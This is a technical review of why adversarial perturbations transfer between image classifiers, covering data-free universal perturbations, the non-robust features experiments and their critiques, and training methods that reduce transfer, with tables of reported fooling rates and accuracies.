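Mopuri and Garg (2017), in *Fast Feature Fool*, built universal perturbations without showing the source network a single image. Their method tries to over-excite the network's layers. It starts with random noise v and adjusts it to lower the following loss, keeping every value between −10 and 10:

loss = −log( m₁(v) × m₂(v) × … × m_K(v) )

Here mᵢ(v) is the average activation of convolutional layer i when the network receives only v as its input. Because the activations are multiplied together, one layer with low activation keeps the whole product small, so the method has to raise activation in every layer. False activation in one layer is meant to corrupt the input to the next, until the final layers can no longer detect the content of the real image. Mopuri and Garg did use some data, 1,000 held-out images, to choose which version of the perturbation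 to keep.

*Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu, 2018) introduces an improved version called GD-UAP. It replaces the average activation with the Euclidean length of the layer's activations. It can also add v to Gaussian noise with the same average and range as real pixels, which trains v to work against a strong background. It chooses the final v using photographs from an unrelated collection.

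The table gives average fooling rates for the five networks that appear in all three studies: CaffeNet, VGG-F, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19. No pixel value changes by more than 10.

| Perturbation | Images used to build it | On its source network | On the other four networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original universal perturbation | 10,000 training photographs | 84.4% | 53.6% |
| GD-UAP | None, only noise with the range of real pixels | 75.6% | 50.2% |
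| Fast Feature Fool | None | 61.9% | 41.3% |
| Uniform random noise | None | No source | 10.6% (all five) |

Photographs helped more on the source network than on the others. With GoogLeNet as the source, Fast Feature Fool transferred slightly better to all four other networks than the original method did, but it fooled GoogLeNet itself much less often (56.4% against 78.9%). A GD-UAP pattern built on ResNet-152 fooled CaffeNet slightly more often than it fooled ResNet-152. Over-excitation seems to produce patterns that disturb many networks, while real photographs let the attacker fit the pattern more closely to one.

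The original algorithm needs photographs. When Mopuri and colleagues ran it on GoogLeNet with Gaussian noise as the input instead, the resulting perturbation had a fooling rate of 10.6%, about the same as a random perturbation. The algorithm works by pushing images across decision boundaries, and the boundaries around noise are apparently a poor guide to those around photographs.

The data-free results look stronger than they are for two reasons. First, the random noise used for comparison is a smaller change than the attack. Uniform noise between −10 and 10 has a root-mean-square size of only 5.8, while the optimization pushes many of the attack's pixels to the limit of 10. Second, many of the labels that change were already wrong. Hayes and Danezis reran Fast Feature Fool and measured errors instead of label changes. It raised the error rates of the networks it was built on from 29% to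 41% for VGG-19, from 22% to 37% for ResNet-152 and from 23% to 34% for Inception-v3. In their tests, the original algorithm raised the same three error rates to between 74% and 88%.

Even so, transfer without images counts against the idea that a universal perturbation transfers because it encodes statistics of the photographs used to build it. It is much weaker evidence against a role for dataset statistics in general, because the source and target networks were all trained on ImageNet, and any regularity in ImageNet can still reach the perturbation through the source network's weights.

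Changing the target's training data tests this more directly. Mopuri and Garg tested data-free perturbations built on ImageNet networks on networks of the same design trained on Places-205, a collection of scene photographs. The fooling rate changed by 4.0 percentage points for VGG-16 and 6.1 for GoogLeNet, compared with 18.9 and 24.5 for the original method, which uses ImageNet photographs. The data-free perturbations therefore depend little on ImageNet's particular labels. They could still depend on features that a network learns from any large collection of photographs, or on the design that the source and target shared.

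Mopuri and colleagues also attacked a hybrid network whose first layers apply a fixed mathematical transform instead of learned filters. GD-UAP patterns built without photographs on VGG-13 or ResNet-18 fooled the hybrid 25% to 31% of the time, and fooled the other of those two networks 35% to 45% of the time. The hybrid has no learned features in its early layers, so shared early features can't fully explain the transfer, though the lower rates suggest that they contribute. Without a noise baseline for the hybrid, it's hard to tell how much of its fooling rate came from transfer.

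Data-free methods have since caught up with the original algorithm on the source network. In *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*, Lee, Song and Son (2025) noticed that patterns made without images contain evidence of many classes. DenseNet-121 labelled one such pattern "safe", but cropped parts of it "brain coral", "puck" and "slot". Their method mixes the unfinished perturbation with noise, crops pieces from it, enlarges and transforms them, and treats them as images to attack. Its fooling rate on the source network averaged 89.95% over five networks, compared with 70.88% for GD-UAP. The original algorithm averaged 82.5% on nearly the same five. Lee and colleagues also report that their perturbations transfer better than those of earlier data-free methods and even beat methods that use training data.

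Learned features explain these results better than over-excitation alone does. A network's weights evidently hold enough information about the classes for an attacker to recover class-like patterns, and using those patterns makes the attack stronger.

GD-UAP is still used where transfer doesn't matter. *LymphNode* (2026) uses it to lock a particular model against unauthorized users. It chose GD-UAP because methods designed for transfer typically need extensive training data, while a lock only has to work on one known model.

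### Sources with little training or none

A source network can also have less training than its target. In *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, Miller and Vosoughi (2020) saved copies of networks throughout their training on CIFAR-10. They used each copy to build attacks on single images, rather than universal perturbations, with a budget of 5% of the pixel range. Partly trained copies were better sources than fully trained ones. With a ResNet-18 as the source and a multi-step attack, the best partly trained copy reduced the accuracy of five separately trained targets to 2–6%, compared with 16–27% for the fully trained copy. In a test between two ResNet-18s, the best sources came from epochs 20 to 40 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), while full training took 80 to 90 epochs.

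On ImageNet the advantage was usually smaller. Attacks from a partly trained ResNet-18 left GoogLeNet with 18.3% accuracy, while attacks from the fully trained version left it with 24.1%. With MobileNetV2 as the source, partial training made the attack slightly weaker on three of the five targets.

Miller and Vosoughi attribute the effect to the shape of the loss. A partly trained network has a less sharply curved loss, so an attack is less likely to get stuck at a peak that exists only in the source network. If so, the last stage of training adds detail specific to one network that hinders transfer. This weakens the idea that transfer depends on the finished set of learned features. But a network has already learned a great deal after 20 epochs, so the result is compatible with transfer through features learned early.

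Testing a network with random weights would distinguish the two explanations, because it has the same layers and convolutions as a trained network but has learned nothing. If over-exciting it produced patterns that fooled trained networks about as well as GD-UAP's do, the built-in bias of convolution would explain most of the transfer. If the patterns did no better than noise, learned features would be the more likely cause. Mopuri and colleagues ran their method only on trained networks, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

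They also compared their patterns only with noise in which every pixel is independent. The patterns have visible structure, and convolutional filters respond to structure, so *procedural noise* would be a fairer comparison. This is texture generated by a formula, such as the imitation clouds and wood grain used in computer graphics, and it requires neither a network nor any images. Only the fooling rate above what such textures reach could be credited to the source network's training.

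Even the type of simple noise makes a large difference to the fooling rate. Mopuri and colleagues measured a rate of 8.4% on VGG-19 with uniform noise capped at 10. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2019) measured 23.6% on a VGG-19 with Gaussian noise under the same cap, in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*. When they raised the cap to 32, noise alone changed 61.1% of VGG-19's labels and 39.9% of DenseNet-121's. A high fooling rate at that cap is therefore little evidence of a shared weakness.

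Not every structured pattern is effective, though. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried the average of ImageNet's photographs as a perturbation, and it fooled CaffeNet far less often than a universal perturbation of the same length. On MNIST, by contrast, shifting images along the difference between two class averages fooled several kinds of model, as described in the previous section. That difference contains information about how the classes differ, which the overall average lacks. So how well a pattern made without a network fools models probably depends on the dataset statistics it contains as well as on its texture.

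### Other tasks and other kinds of image

GD-UAP's loss doesn't use labels, so the method can be applied to networks that don't classify whole images. Mopuri and colleagues tried it on semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel, and on depth estimation, in which it predicts distances. They measured segmentation by the overlap between predicted and true regions, on a scale from 0 to 100. Patterns built without photographs lowered the overlap from 46.2 to 10.4 for a network based on AlexNet and from 74.9 to 58.7 for a larger one based on ResNet-101. Random noise lowered these scores to 45.7 and 73.4.

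In depth estimation, a network based on ResNet-50 normally predicted depth to within a set tolerance for 82.9% of pixels. Noise reduced this only to 82.7%, but the GD-UAP pattern reduced it to 46.0%, below the 63.8% achieved by always predicting the average depth of the training images. A second depth network, based on VGG, fell less, from 80.3% to 65.8%.

The budget was again 10 per pixel value. These are large effects, but Mopuri and colleagues tested each pattern on the network they had built it on. The method therefore worked across tasks, but they never tried a pattern built for one task on another. The depth results weaken the idea that every universal perturbation needs a dominant class or a set of aligned class boundaries, because a network that predicts distances has neither. Over-excitation of the convolutional layers can explain the damage in all three tasks.

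Naseer and colleagues came closer to testing transfer between domains. They trained a *generator*, a network that takes an image and returns an altered copy within the budget. The generator learns to increase the difference between a fixed classifier's outputs on the original and altered images. The perturbation can vary from image to image, so it isn't universal, but the trained generator can alter any image without further optimization.

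They trained some generators on about 80,000 paintings and others on about 50,000 comics, then used them to alter ImageNet photographs. With ResNet-152 as the fixed classifier and a cap of 10, the fooling rate on VGG-16 was 88.9% for the generator trained on comics, 87.0% for the one trained on paintings, and 95.4% for one trained on ImageNet's own photographs. From VGG-16 to ResNet-152, comics worked better than ImageNet photographs (58.2% against 52.6%).

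Like the data-free methods, this shows that the attacker's images matter little. The fixed classifiers in these tests had learned from ImageNet, so source and target still shared a task and a training set. The fooling rates are also not high for every target. *NAT* (2025) compared several generators on 41 networks and reported an average fooling rate of 40.7% for the method of Naseer and colleagues.

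*NAT* trains each generator to disrupt one chosen neuron in the source network. Its 20 best generators, ranked by their success on a DenseNet-121, all beat the older methods on every target, but their fooling rates on ResNet-152 ranged from 50.3% to 81.9%. This large effect of neuron choice suggests that some internal features are more widely shared than others. It is only weak evidence, because a perturbation aimed at one neuron inevitably disturbs many others.

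In their most demanding test, Naseer and colleagues also changed the source classifier to ChexNet, a DenseNet-121 trained to diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays, and trained one of the generators on X-rays. The table gives fooling rates on ImageNet photographs for three ImageNet classifiers.

| Cause of the change | Cap per pixel value | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 10 | 23.6% | 18.1% | 17.1% |
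| Generator trained on X-rays | 10 | 40.8% | 22.0% | 20.5% |
| Generator trained on comics | 10 | 48.5% | 33.7% | 31.8% |
| Gaussian noise | 32 | 61.1% | 47.2% | 39.9% |
| Generator trained on X-rays | 32 | 88.1% | 62.2% | 59.5% |
| Generator trained on comics | 32 | 87.9% | 71.9% | 71.9% |

The success rates of about 88% and 72% that Naseer and colleagues emphasize come from the larger cap. With the smaller cap, the generator trained on X-rays did only about four percentage points better than noise on ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, and 17 points better on VGG-19. The generator trained on comics did 15 to 25 points better. Some transfer therefore remains when the source classifier was trained on a different task and different images, but much less than when both classifiers were trained on ImageNet.

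This is the best evidence here that transfer doesn't require shared labels or a shared dataset. It would be stronger if we knew that ChexNet had started from random weights. Developers of medical classifiers often start from a network already trained on ImageNet, and Naseer and colleagues don't say whether ChexNet began that way. If it did, it may have kept filters learned from the same photographs its target models were trained on.

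The drop in transfer is also evidence against the built-in bias of convolution as the main cause, because all the networks in the table are convolutional. DenseNet-121 was fooled no more often than the other two targets in any of these tests, although it has the same design as ChexNet and should have been the easiest target if design mattered most. The target doesn't need to be convolutional either, since the attacks that Wang and colleagues built on a ResNet-50 also fooled vision transformers.

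## The non-robust features experiments

Park and colleagues measured how much information perturbations carry about labels by training new networks on them. Ilyas and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2019 to support their claim that attacks transfer because networks learn the same non-robust, or fragile, features. They argued that networks rely on these features because they improve accuracy on ordinary images.

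### Features as functions of the input

The definitions assume two classes, with a label y of +1 or −1. A feature f, which can be any function of the input x, is scaled so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. It is *ρ-useful*, for some ρ above 0, if

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

where E is the average over the data. A useful feature therefore tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. It is *γ-robustly useful* if it still predicts the label after an attacker has made the most harmful allowed change δ to each input:

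E[ inf_δ y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

Here inf_δ is the lowest value that an allowed δ can produce. A *useful, non-robust feature* meets the first condition for some ρ clearly above 0 but fails the second for every γ of 0 or more, so under attack it indicates the wrong class on average.

Suppose each input consists of two numbers. The first averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a bell-shaped spread and a standard deviation of 1. The second averages only +0.1 and −0.1, but its standard deviation is 0.05. The second number predicts the class better, since its sign is right about 98% of the time, compared with 84% for the first. After scaling, the usefulness of the first is 0.71 and that of the second is 0.89. If an attacker can shift either number by 0.2, these fall to 0.57 and −0.89. A classifier trained only for accuracy will still rely heavily on the second number. Ilyas and colleagues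 proved their theoretical results in a setting of this type, where classifiers are vulnerable because a change that is small by the attacker's measure can be large compared with the natural spread of the data.

These definitions make a non-robust feature a dataset statistic judged against a perturbation budget, not a part of any network.

The definition is also so permissive that every dataset has non-robust features. For any robust feature, one can construct a non-robust one that has the same values on all real data and differs only on inputs that never occur naturally. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, called the definition vacuous for this reason. Evidence for the account therefore has to come from experiments showing that networks learn such features and that the features help them classify new images.

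### The relabelling experiment

The main experiment has six steps:

1. Train an ordinary ResNet-50 on a set of images.
2. Choose a target class t for each training image.
3. Alter the image slightly so that the ResNet-50 classifies it as t.
4. Label the altered image t.
5. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images and their new labels.
6. Test the new network on ordinary images with their true labels.

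On CIFAR-10, each alteration had a Euclidean length of at most 0.5, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. An alteration of length 0.5, spread evenly over the image, changes each pixel value by about 2.3 on a scale of 0 to 255. A person still sees the original object, so most of the new training set looks mislabelled to them.

Ilyas and colleagues chose the targets in two ways. In the random version, each image got a random target class. In the fixed version, the target was always the next class in the list, so every dog, for example, was labeled "frog". They also ran the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, a set of ImageNet's animal photographs grouped into nine broad classes. The table gives accuracy on ordinary test images.

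| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images, true labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed version is the harder test, even though it produced the lower accuracy. The visible object has almost nothing to do with the new label when targets are random, but predicts it perfectly when they are fixed. A network that learned from the visible objects in the fixed version would label ordinary images of dogs as frogs and score close to zero, well below the 10% expected from guessing. The new network gave the true label 43.7% of the time and the shifted label only 16.2% of the time.

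The random version also has a flaw that the fixed one avoids, which is that the attack can make robust features slightly predictive of the new labels. Suppose a robust feature has the value +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can shift it by 0.1. Random relabelling removes the feature's correlation with the label, but the attack then moves it 0.1 towards the image's new label. That small correlation may be enough to learn from. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) measured the effect with ten features taken from an adversarially trained linear classifier, whose robustness one can calculate. A linear classifier using only these features reached 23.5% accuracy when trained on the random version and 6.81% when trained on the fixed version.

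So robust features could account for about a quarter of the above-chance accuracy in the random version, and perhaps more, since Goh tested only linear features. In the fixed version, they bias the network towards wrong answers. Ilyas and colleagues got similar figures in a control where an adversarially trained network produced the alterations. New networks scored 25.2% with random targets and 5.8% with fixed ones.

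The fixed version also rules out a possibility that Goh raised in another comment. A feature can count as useful and non-robust merely because it mixes a robust, useful part with a fragile, useless one. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that an attack on such a mixture would change only the useless part. The useful part would keep its original value but be paired with the wrong label, so the new network would fail on ordinary images.

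The basic result is well replicated. Goh and Nakkiran were both sceptical at first but reproduced it with their own code, according to *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), the introduction to a set of comments and replies in the online journal Distill. *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) extended the result to five collections of small medical images. New networks trained on altered images reached 59.24% accuracy on one collection of tissue images, where guessing would give 11%, and 81.62% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where guessing would give 50%.

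Mouton and colleagues used only random targets, so robust features may have leaked into their data too. With only two classes, though, as in the pneumonia task, a target that always differs from the true class is equivalent to a fixed one. Their source and new networks had the same design, and they didn't test whether attacks transfer, so their study supports the claim that useful non-robust features are common but doesn't show whether those features explain transfer.

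It also found that networks trained only on non-robust features usually did little better than guessing on images degraded by corruptions such as blurring and added noise. On the tissue images, an ordinary network's accuracy fell from 88.55% to 24.89%, while an adversarially trained one's fell from 76.08% to 45.78%. The networks had evidently learned features tied to the fine detail of one collection of images.

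### Five architectures

The relabelling experiment shows that perturbations contain information about the classes. To connect this with transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five different designs on the fixed-target CIFAR-10 set and measured how often attacks built on the ResNet-50 fooled an ordinarily trained network of each design. Designs that learned more from the relabelled images were also fooled more often. At Nakkiran's suggestion, they repeated the comparison with targeted attacks, counting only cases where the attacked network gave the attacker's chosen label, and found the same pattern.

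A trend across five network designs rules out very few explanations. Chance is unlikely if the trend is clear, because two unrelated rankings of five designs would agree perfectly only once in 120 times. But a correlation across five points has to exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and many properties of a network could produce such a correlation. For example, a design that resembles the ResNet-50 might both learn more easily from images altered to suit a ResNet-50 and be easier to fool with them. Separating these explanations would take many more designs, preferably including some that resemble the ResNet-50 but learn badly from its perturbations, or some that differ from it but learn well from them.

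Both measurements also depend on whether networks of a given design respond similarly to real objects and to perturbations aimed at the same class, so they are likely to be correlated whatever the reason for that similarity. An attack aimed at "frog" transfers to a network trained on ordinary photographs if that network responds to the perturbation as it would to a real frog. A network trained on "frog" perturbations does well on the test if it responds to a real frog as it does to the perturbations.

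All five ordinary networks learned the same task from the same dataset, so the data can't explain why attacks transferred better to some than to others. The differences must come from what each design learns from that data, though the paper doesn't emphasize this.

Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2023), in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, found that a transferred attack tends to make the second model give the same wrong answer as the first. But different wrong answers occurred even between similar models, however large the perturbation. They explain this by proposing that two models can respond to the same non-robust features but use them differently. If so, two models may be sensitive to the same pattern but associate it with different classes.

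### Attacks that neither transfer nor teach

Nakkiran set out to build adversarial examples that work on one network only. The method uses the network under attack, f, and ten other ResNet-18s, f₁ to f₁₀, trained on the same data from different random starting weights. It looks for a small change to the image x that lowers this total:

L(f, x, t) + average of L(fᵢ, x, y)

L is each network's loss, t the attacker's target and y the true class. The first term pushes f towards predicting t, while the second keeps the other ten networks predicting y. Nakkiran then tested the attacks on a newly trained ResNet-18 that was not used in the search, and used them in the fixed version of the relabelling experiment.

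| CIFAR-10 result | Ordinary attack, cap of 8/255 per pixel value | Nakkiran's attack, same cap | Ordinary attack, length up to 2.5 | Nakkiran's attack, same length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fools the source network | 99.6% | 98.6% | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| Produces the same wrong label in a new network | 52.1% | 0.8% | 82.5% | 1.7% |
| Accuracy on true labels after training on the attacks | 23.7% | 2.5% | 33.2% | 2.8% |
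| Agreement with shifted labels after training on the attacks | 40.4% | 75.9% | 27.3% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's specially constructed attacks almost always fooled the model they were made on but almost never transferred, and a network trained on them learned only to match the visible objects to their shifted labels. Nakkiran concluded that some adversarial examples are simply bugs in one trained classifier. The results for ordinary attacks also qualify the original finding. When the change to each pixel was capped, the new network followed the visible object more often than the faint pattern, so a preference for non-robust features isn't universal.

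Overfitting can produce adversarial examples even when the data contain no non-robust features. Nakkiran created a task with all-black and all-white images, a little pixel noise and 10% wrong labels. A simple linear classifier for this task is robust to changes of up to 0.9 in each pixel value. A ResNet-18 was also robust after one pass through the data, but once it had been trained long enough to memorize the wrong labels, changes of 0.01 altered its predictions on almost every test image.

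In reply, Engstrom and colleagues wrote that they had never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They also added Nakkiran's dataset to their plot of the five architectures, where it fitted the trend by scoring low on both learning and transfer. This sixth point supports the trend less than it appears to, because Nakkiran's search removes anything that ten ResNet-18s would recognize as the target class. The resulting dataset was bound to teach another ResNet-18 very little about that class.

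The experiment is more informative about shared training data. Nakkiran's networks had the same architecture and training set and differed only in their random initialization, yet one could have a weakness that none of the others had, so training on the same data is not enough to make every attack transfer. The attacks that transfer are the ones that carry information about the classes.

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), Crawford, Khanna and colleagues measured how common the two kinds of attack are. They trained four more networks that differed from the attacked one only in their random start. They then compared the four networks' average output for the original image with that for its adversarial version, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. They divided this distance by the typical distance between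 ordinary images of the two classes to get a score. A score near 1 means the other networks respond to the altered image as a different kind of object, so the attack has changed features of the data, while a score near 0 means their outputs barely change, so the attack exploits a bug.

The table shows the share of successful targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.10. The second column is for sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a training method that favours weights whose loss stays low when the weights shift slightly.

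| Cap per pixel value | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Trained with SAM | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | | | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | | | 3.5% |

Very small attacks on an ordinary network are mostly bugs, but at 8/255, a common budget in transfer studies, almost none are. This helps explain why larger perturbations transfer better. However, boundary distances offer a simpler explanation for the same pattern, since a longer step is more likely to cross the second network's boundary too.

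The score risks being circular because it defines an attack's use of data features by how other networks react, which is itself a form of transfer. Crawford and colleagues therefore checked it in two other ways. New networks trained on Nakkiran-style attacks scored 11.3% with random targets and 7.8% with fixed ones, compared with 62.0% and 33.4% for networks trained on ordinary attacks. The researchers also applied small random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes to the attacked images. Ordinary attacks still produced the chosen label 95.1% of the time, compared with 3.9% for Nakkiran-style attacks, where the network usually returned to the correct label. Both checks compare the extremes, and the researchers acknowledge that real attacks probably lie on a continuum between them.

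The networks trained with SAM are better evidence for two separate weaknesses, because SAM reduced one without reducing the other. These networks had far fewer bugs at small budgets than ordinary networks, but changing their data features took a perturbation of the same average length, 0.38. In adversarially trained networks, the average was 1.61.

### Copying the source network

The relabelling experiment uses a trained network to generate every perturbation, so the new network might be learning about that network and only indirectly about the images. *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) argues that the experiment is a disguised form of distillation, which is training one model to imitate another.

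To show this, Wallace left the images unaltered. Wallace trained a ResNet-18 for only two passes through CIFAR-10, used it to label all 50,000 training images, and kept the 18,768 it got wrong. A new ResNet-18, trained only on these images with their wrong labels, reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test set. In another experiment, a network trained on MNIST digits assigned digits to pictures of clothing, so a dress might be labelled an 8. A second network trained on the clothing pictures with these labels then classified real digits with 91.04% accuracy.

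The original authors accepted much of this. They replied that the new network can't be copying the source's weights, because the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures. The new network must instead be learning the features that the source uses, which they called "feature distillation" and regarded as their own hypothesis. They added that the labels on Nakkiran's attacks also match the source network's answers, yet a network trained on them doesn't recover the source's behaviour. Labels that match the source's answers are therefore not sufficient, and the content of the perturbations also matters.

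That is a good reply to the claim that any set of outputs from a network would be enough, but two explanations remain hard to separate. The new network may learn regularities of real images from the perturbations, or it may learn an approximate copy of the source's input-output function, which works on real images because the source does. The digits case suggests that copying can be quite effective, since the clothing pictures were unaltered and contained no digits. *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* gives a mathematical version of the same ambiguity. For a network with one hidden layer and training examples at right angles to one another, it proves that perturbations contain enough class information to learn from, and that the resulting decision boundary matches the one learned from ordinary examples except in certain regions.

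The source network learned its function from data, and the second network in the transfer tests had never seen the source's outputs. If the second network still responds to the source's perturbations, the two must have learned similar responses separately, and the data are the obvious common cause.

### Training without labels

If non-robust features are properties of the images, we might expect other ways of learning from those images to use them too. Li, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) with three kinds of self-supervised learning, which trains a network without labels. Contrastive learning trains the network to recognize that two altered copies come from the same photograph. Masked image modelling trains it to fill in missing patches, and a diffusion model learns to remove noise.

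They made their training sets by another method that Ilyas and colleagues had used. For each photograph, they started with an unrelated image and adjusted it until the last hidden layer of a trained network responded to it as it did to the photograph. The resulting images contain mostly non-robust features if the network was trained in the ordinary way, and mostly robust features if it was trained adversarially.

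Li and colleagues trained networks on such sets with self-supervised methods, fitted a linear classifier to each network's representations, and tested it on ordinary images. They divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieves with the original photographs. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio for any method was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. By contrast, in the supervised experiments of Ilyas and colleagues, networks trained on the two kinds of set were about equally accurate, at 85.4% for robust features and 87.7% for non-robust ones. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning and aren't "real" features.

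This result alone doesn't show that the patterns are missing from the data. A method that trains without labels isn't optimized to keep a faint pattern that matters only for predicting the label, and the distortions used in contrastive learning may erase it. The features also had some predictive value in contrastive learning, where the ratio of 0.433 corresponds to an accuracy of roughly 34%, well above the 10% expected from guessing.

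Li and colleagues ran an experiment in the opposite direction that is harder to dismiss. They extracted non-robust features from a contrastive network and trained new networks on them. Contrastive learning reached 60.0% accuracy, while supervised learning reached only 18.7%, even though it had labels to show which patterns mattered. Each method seems to learn its own non-robust features.

Similarly, attacks built on a supervised ResNet fooled two other supervised designs well but transferred poorly to a contrastive network, even though it was also a ResNet. Part of this gap may come from the attack's objective, since poor transfer can reflect a poor choice of attack, as with the early targeted attacks on ImageNet. A contrastive network with a classifier attached was 78.5% accurate before any attack. Attacking the full contrastive loss reduced its accuracy only to 70.3%, but pushing the representation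 away from its original value reduced it to 33.2%, and attacking the classification loss reduced it to 0.8%.

Even so, two networks with similar designs can learn from the same photographs and share few weaknesses. The training objective evidently affects which patterns a network learns. One can still call this an effect of the data if the labels count as data, since a non-robust feature is by definition a pattern that predicts a label. On that view, a network trained with labels and one trained on the same photographs without them learned from different data.

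### Data or internal features

The non-robust features account attributes transfer mainly to the data. Perturbations that transfer contain patterns that a new network can use to classify ordinary photographs, while perturbations designed not to transfer lack these patterns. The fixed-target experiment makes it very hard to explain this by anything a person can see in the images.

The account also depends on the networks having something in common, because the data contain more patterns than any one network uses. Engstrom and colleagues acknowledge that only certain architectures may be able to learn some of the features behind adversarial examples. The differences among the five architectures and the weak transfer to contrastive networks both suggest that attacks transfer when two networks have learned to use the same patterns.

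Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network on a set that was meant to contain only robust features. It was 85.4% accurate, and 21.85% accurate under attacks of length 0.5. Under the same attacks, an ordinary network keeps no accuracy and the adversarially trained source keeps 70.9%. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment with attacks of up to 8/255 per pixel value, the new network kept only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for its source. Most of the successful attacks were changes to data features, not bugs, so non-robust features had returned. Crawford and colleagues concluded that features depend on how a network processes the input as well as on the dataset.

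These studies don't show that two networks share internal features, in the sense of matching directions in their activations. They determined what the networks respond to from the networks' outputs, and sometimes used one network's hidden layer to build images, but they didn't match the activations of two networks and trace a transferred attack through both.

The account also has trouble explaining why attacks transfer better from robust source networks, as *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* found, since those networks should rely less on non-robust features. It does little to explain why a network is so sensitive to faint patterns. A rival or complementary account attributes this sensitivity to superposition, the encoding of more features than a layer has dimensions.

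## Changing the features while the data stay fixed, and the reverse

Networks trained on the same data usually develop similar features, so the transfer of attacks between them doesn't show whether the shared data or the similar features are responsible. Some researchers have therefore kept the training data fixed and forced networks to learn different features, while others have changed the data and let the features develop freely.

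### Penalizing correlated features

Wiedeman and Wang (2021), in *Disrupting Adversarial Transferability in Deep Neural Networks*, first tried to make networks differ by training pairs of small convolutional networks on MNIST with an extra loss term that held the two sets of weights a chosen distance apart. The distance had no effect on how often attacks transferred. In a late hidden layer, a linear formula could predict one network's activations from the other's almost exactly, with an average correlation of about 0.975, for both attacked and ordinary images. Two networks can evidently have very different weights and still compute nearly the same features, apart from rotation, stretching and shifting.

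They then penalized the correlation itself. Two networks trained side by side on the same images to lower this total:

L₁ + L₂ + λ · [ log(S_total) − log(S_residual) ]

L₁ and L₂ are the networks' ordinary classification losses. S_total is how much the second network's activations vary across a batch of images, and S_residual is the variation left over after the best linear prediction from the first network's activations. The bracket is zero when the first network's activations don't help predict the second's, and grows as the prediction improves. The weight λ was 0.05.

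In one pair of networks that Wiedeman and Wang plotted, the penalty lowered the share of variance that the two networks had in common, measured along each network's main direction of variation, from 99.1% to 60.5%. Average accuracy rose from 94.5% to 95.4% for convolutional networks and fell from 98.2% to 96.2% for fully connected ones. They report a considerable drop in transfer for both designs, with one-step and multi-step attacks. The drop was smaller for larger perturbations, possibly because these made the images unlike anything in the training data.

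This is fairly good evidence that transfer depends on shared features. The networks were trained only on ordinary images, which are also all the penalty uses, so the drop in transfer was a side effect of changing their representations. However, the penalty covers only linear relationships in one layer. A network could lower it by encoding the same information nonlinearly, or by adding variation that its final layer doesn't use. Adding unused variation shouldn't reduce transfer, so the networks probably did change some features that they use. Another limitation is that MNIST is an unusually easy dataset, with many ways to tell the digits apart.

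Wiedeman and Wang also trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, with two pathways that shared their outer layers. The same penalty kept the pathways' middle layers different. When more layers were separate, an attack aimed at both pathways was less likely to spoil both reconstructions. This would be expected if a perturbation that takes effect in a shared layer damages everything downstream, though the versions with more separate layers also had more weights.

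### Training networks to have different weaknesses

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, targeted the weaknesses directly. Their method trains an ensemble, a group of networks whose outputs are averaged, as follows:

1. Take a training image x and an unrelated image s.
2. For one network j, find an altered version z of s that makes a hidden layer of j respond as it does to x. In symbols, minimize ‖h_j(z) − h_j(x)‖², where h_j is the layer's output and no pixel of z may differ from s by more than ε.
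3. Train each of the other networks to give z the correct label of s.
4. Do this for every network in turn, choosing a new layer at random in each epoch.

The altered image still looks like s, but network j tends to classify it as x. The other networks therefore learn to ignore the fragile patterns that misled j, but they can still use others.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on ensembles of three ResNet-20 networks trained on CIFAR-10. When attacks could change each pixel value by at most 0.03 (about 8/255), only 3% to 6% of those that fooled one network also fooled another. The transfer rate was 60% to 70% with an older method called ADP, which trains the networks to assign different probabilities to the less likely classes. With another called GAL, which pushes the networks' gradients apart, the rate exceeded 80% between two of the three networks.

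The table gives the accuracy of whole ensembles. For the transferred attacks, Yang and colleagues used ordinary ensembles to make 30 altered versions of each image, and counted the image as correct only if the tested ensemble classified all 30 correctly.

| Ensemble of three networks | Ordinary images | Transferred attacks, cap 0.03 | Direct attacks, cap 0.01 | Direct attacks, cap 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
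| Ordinary training | 93.9% | 0% | 1.1% | 0% |
| ADP | 92.8% | 0% | 9.3% | 0% |
| GAL | 88.3% | 39.8% | 9.3% | 0% |
| DVERGE | 91.3% | 51.0% | 37.4% | 2.2% |
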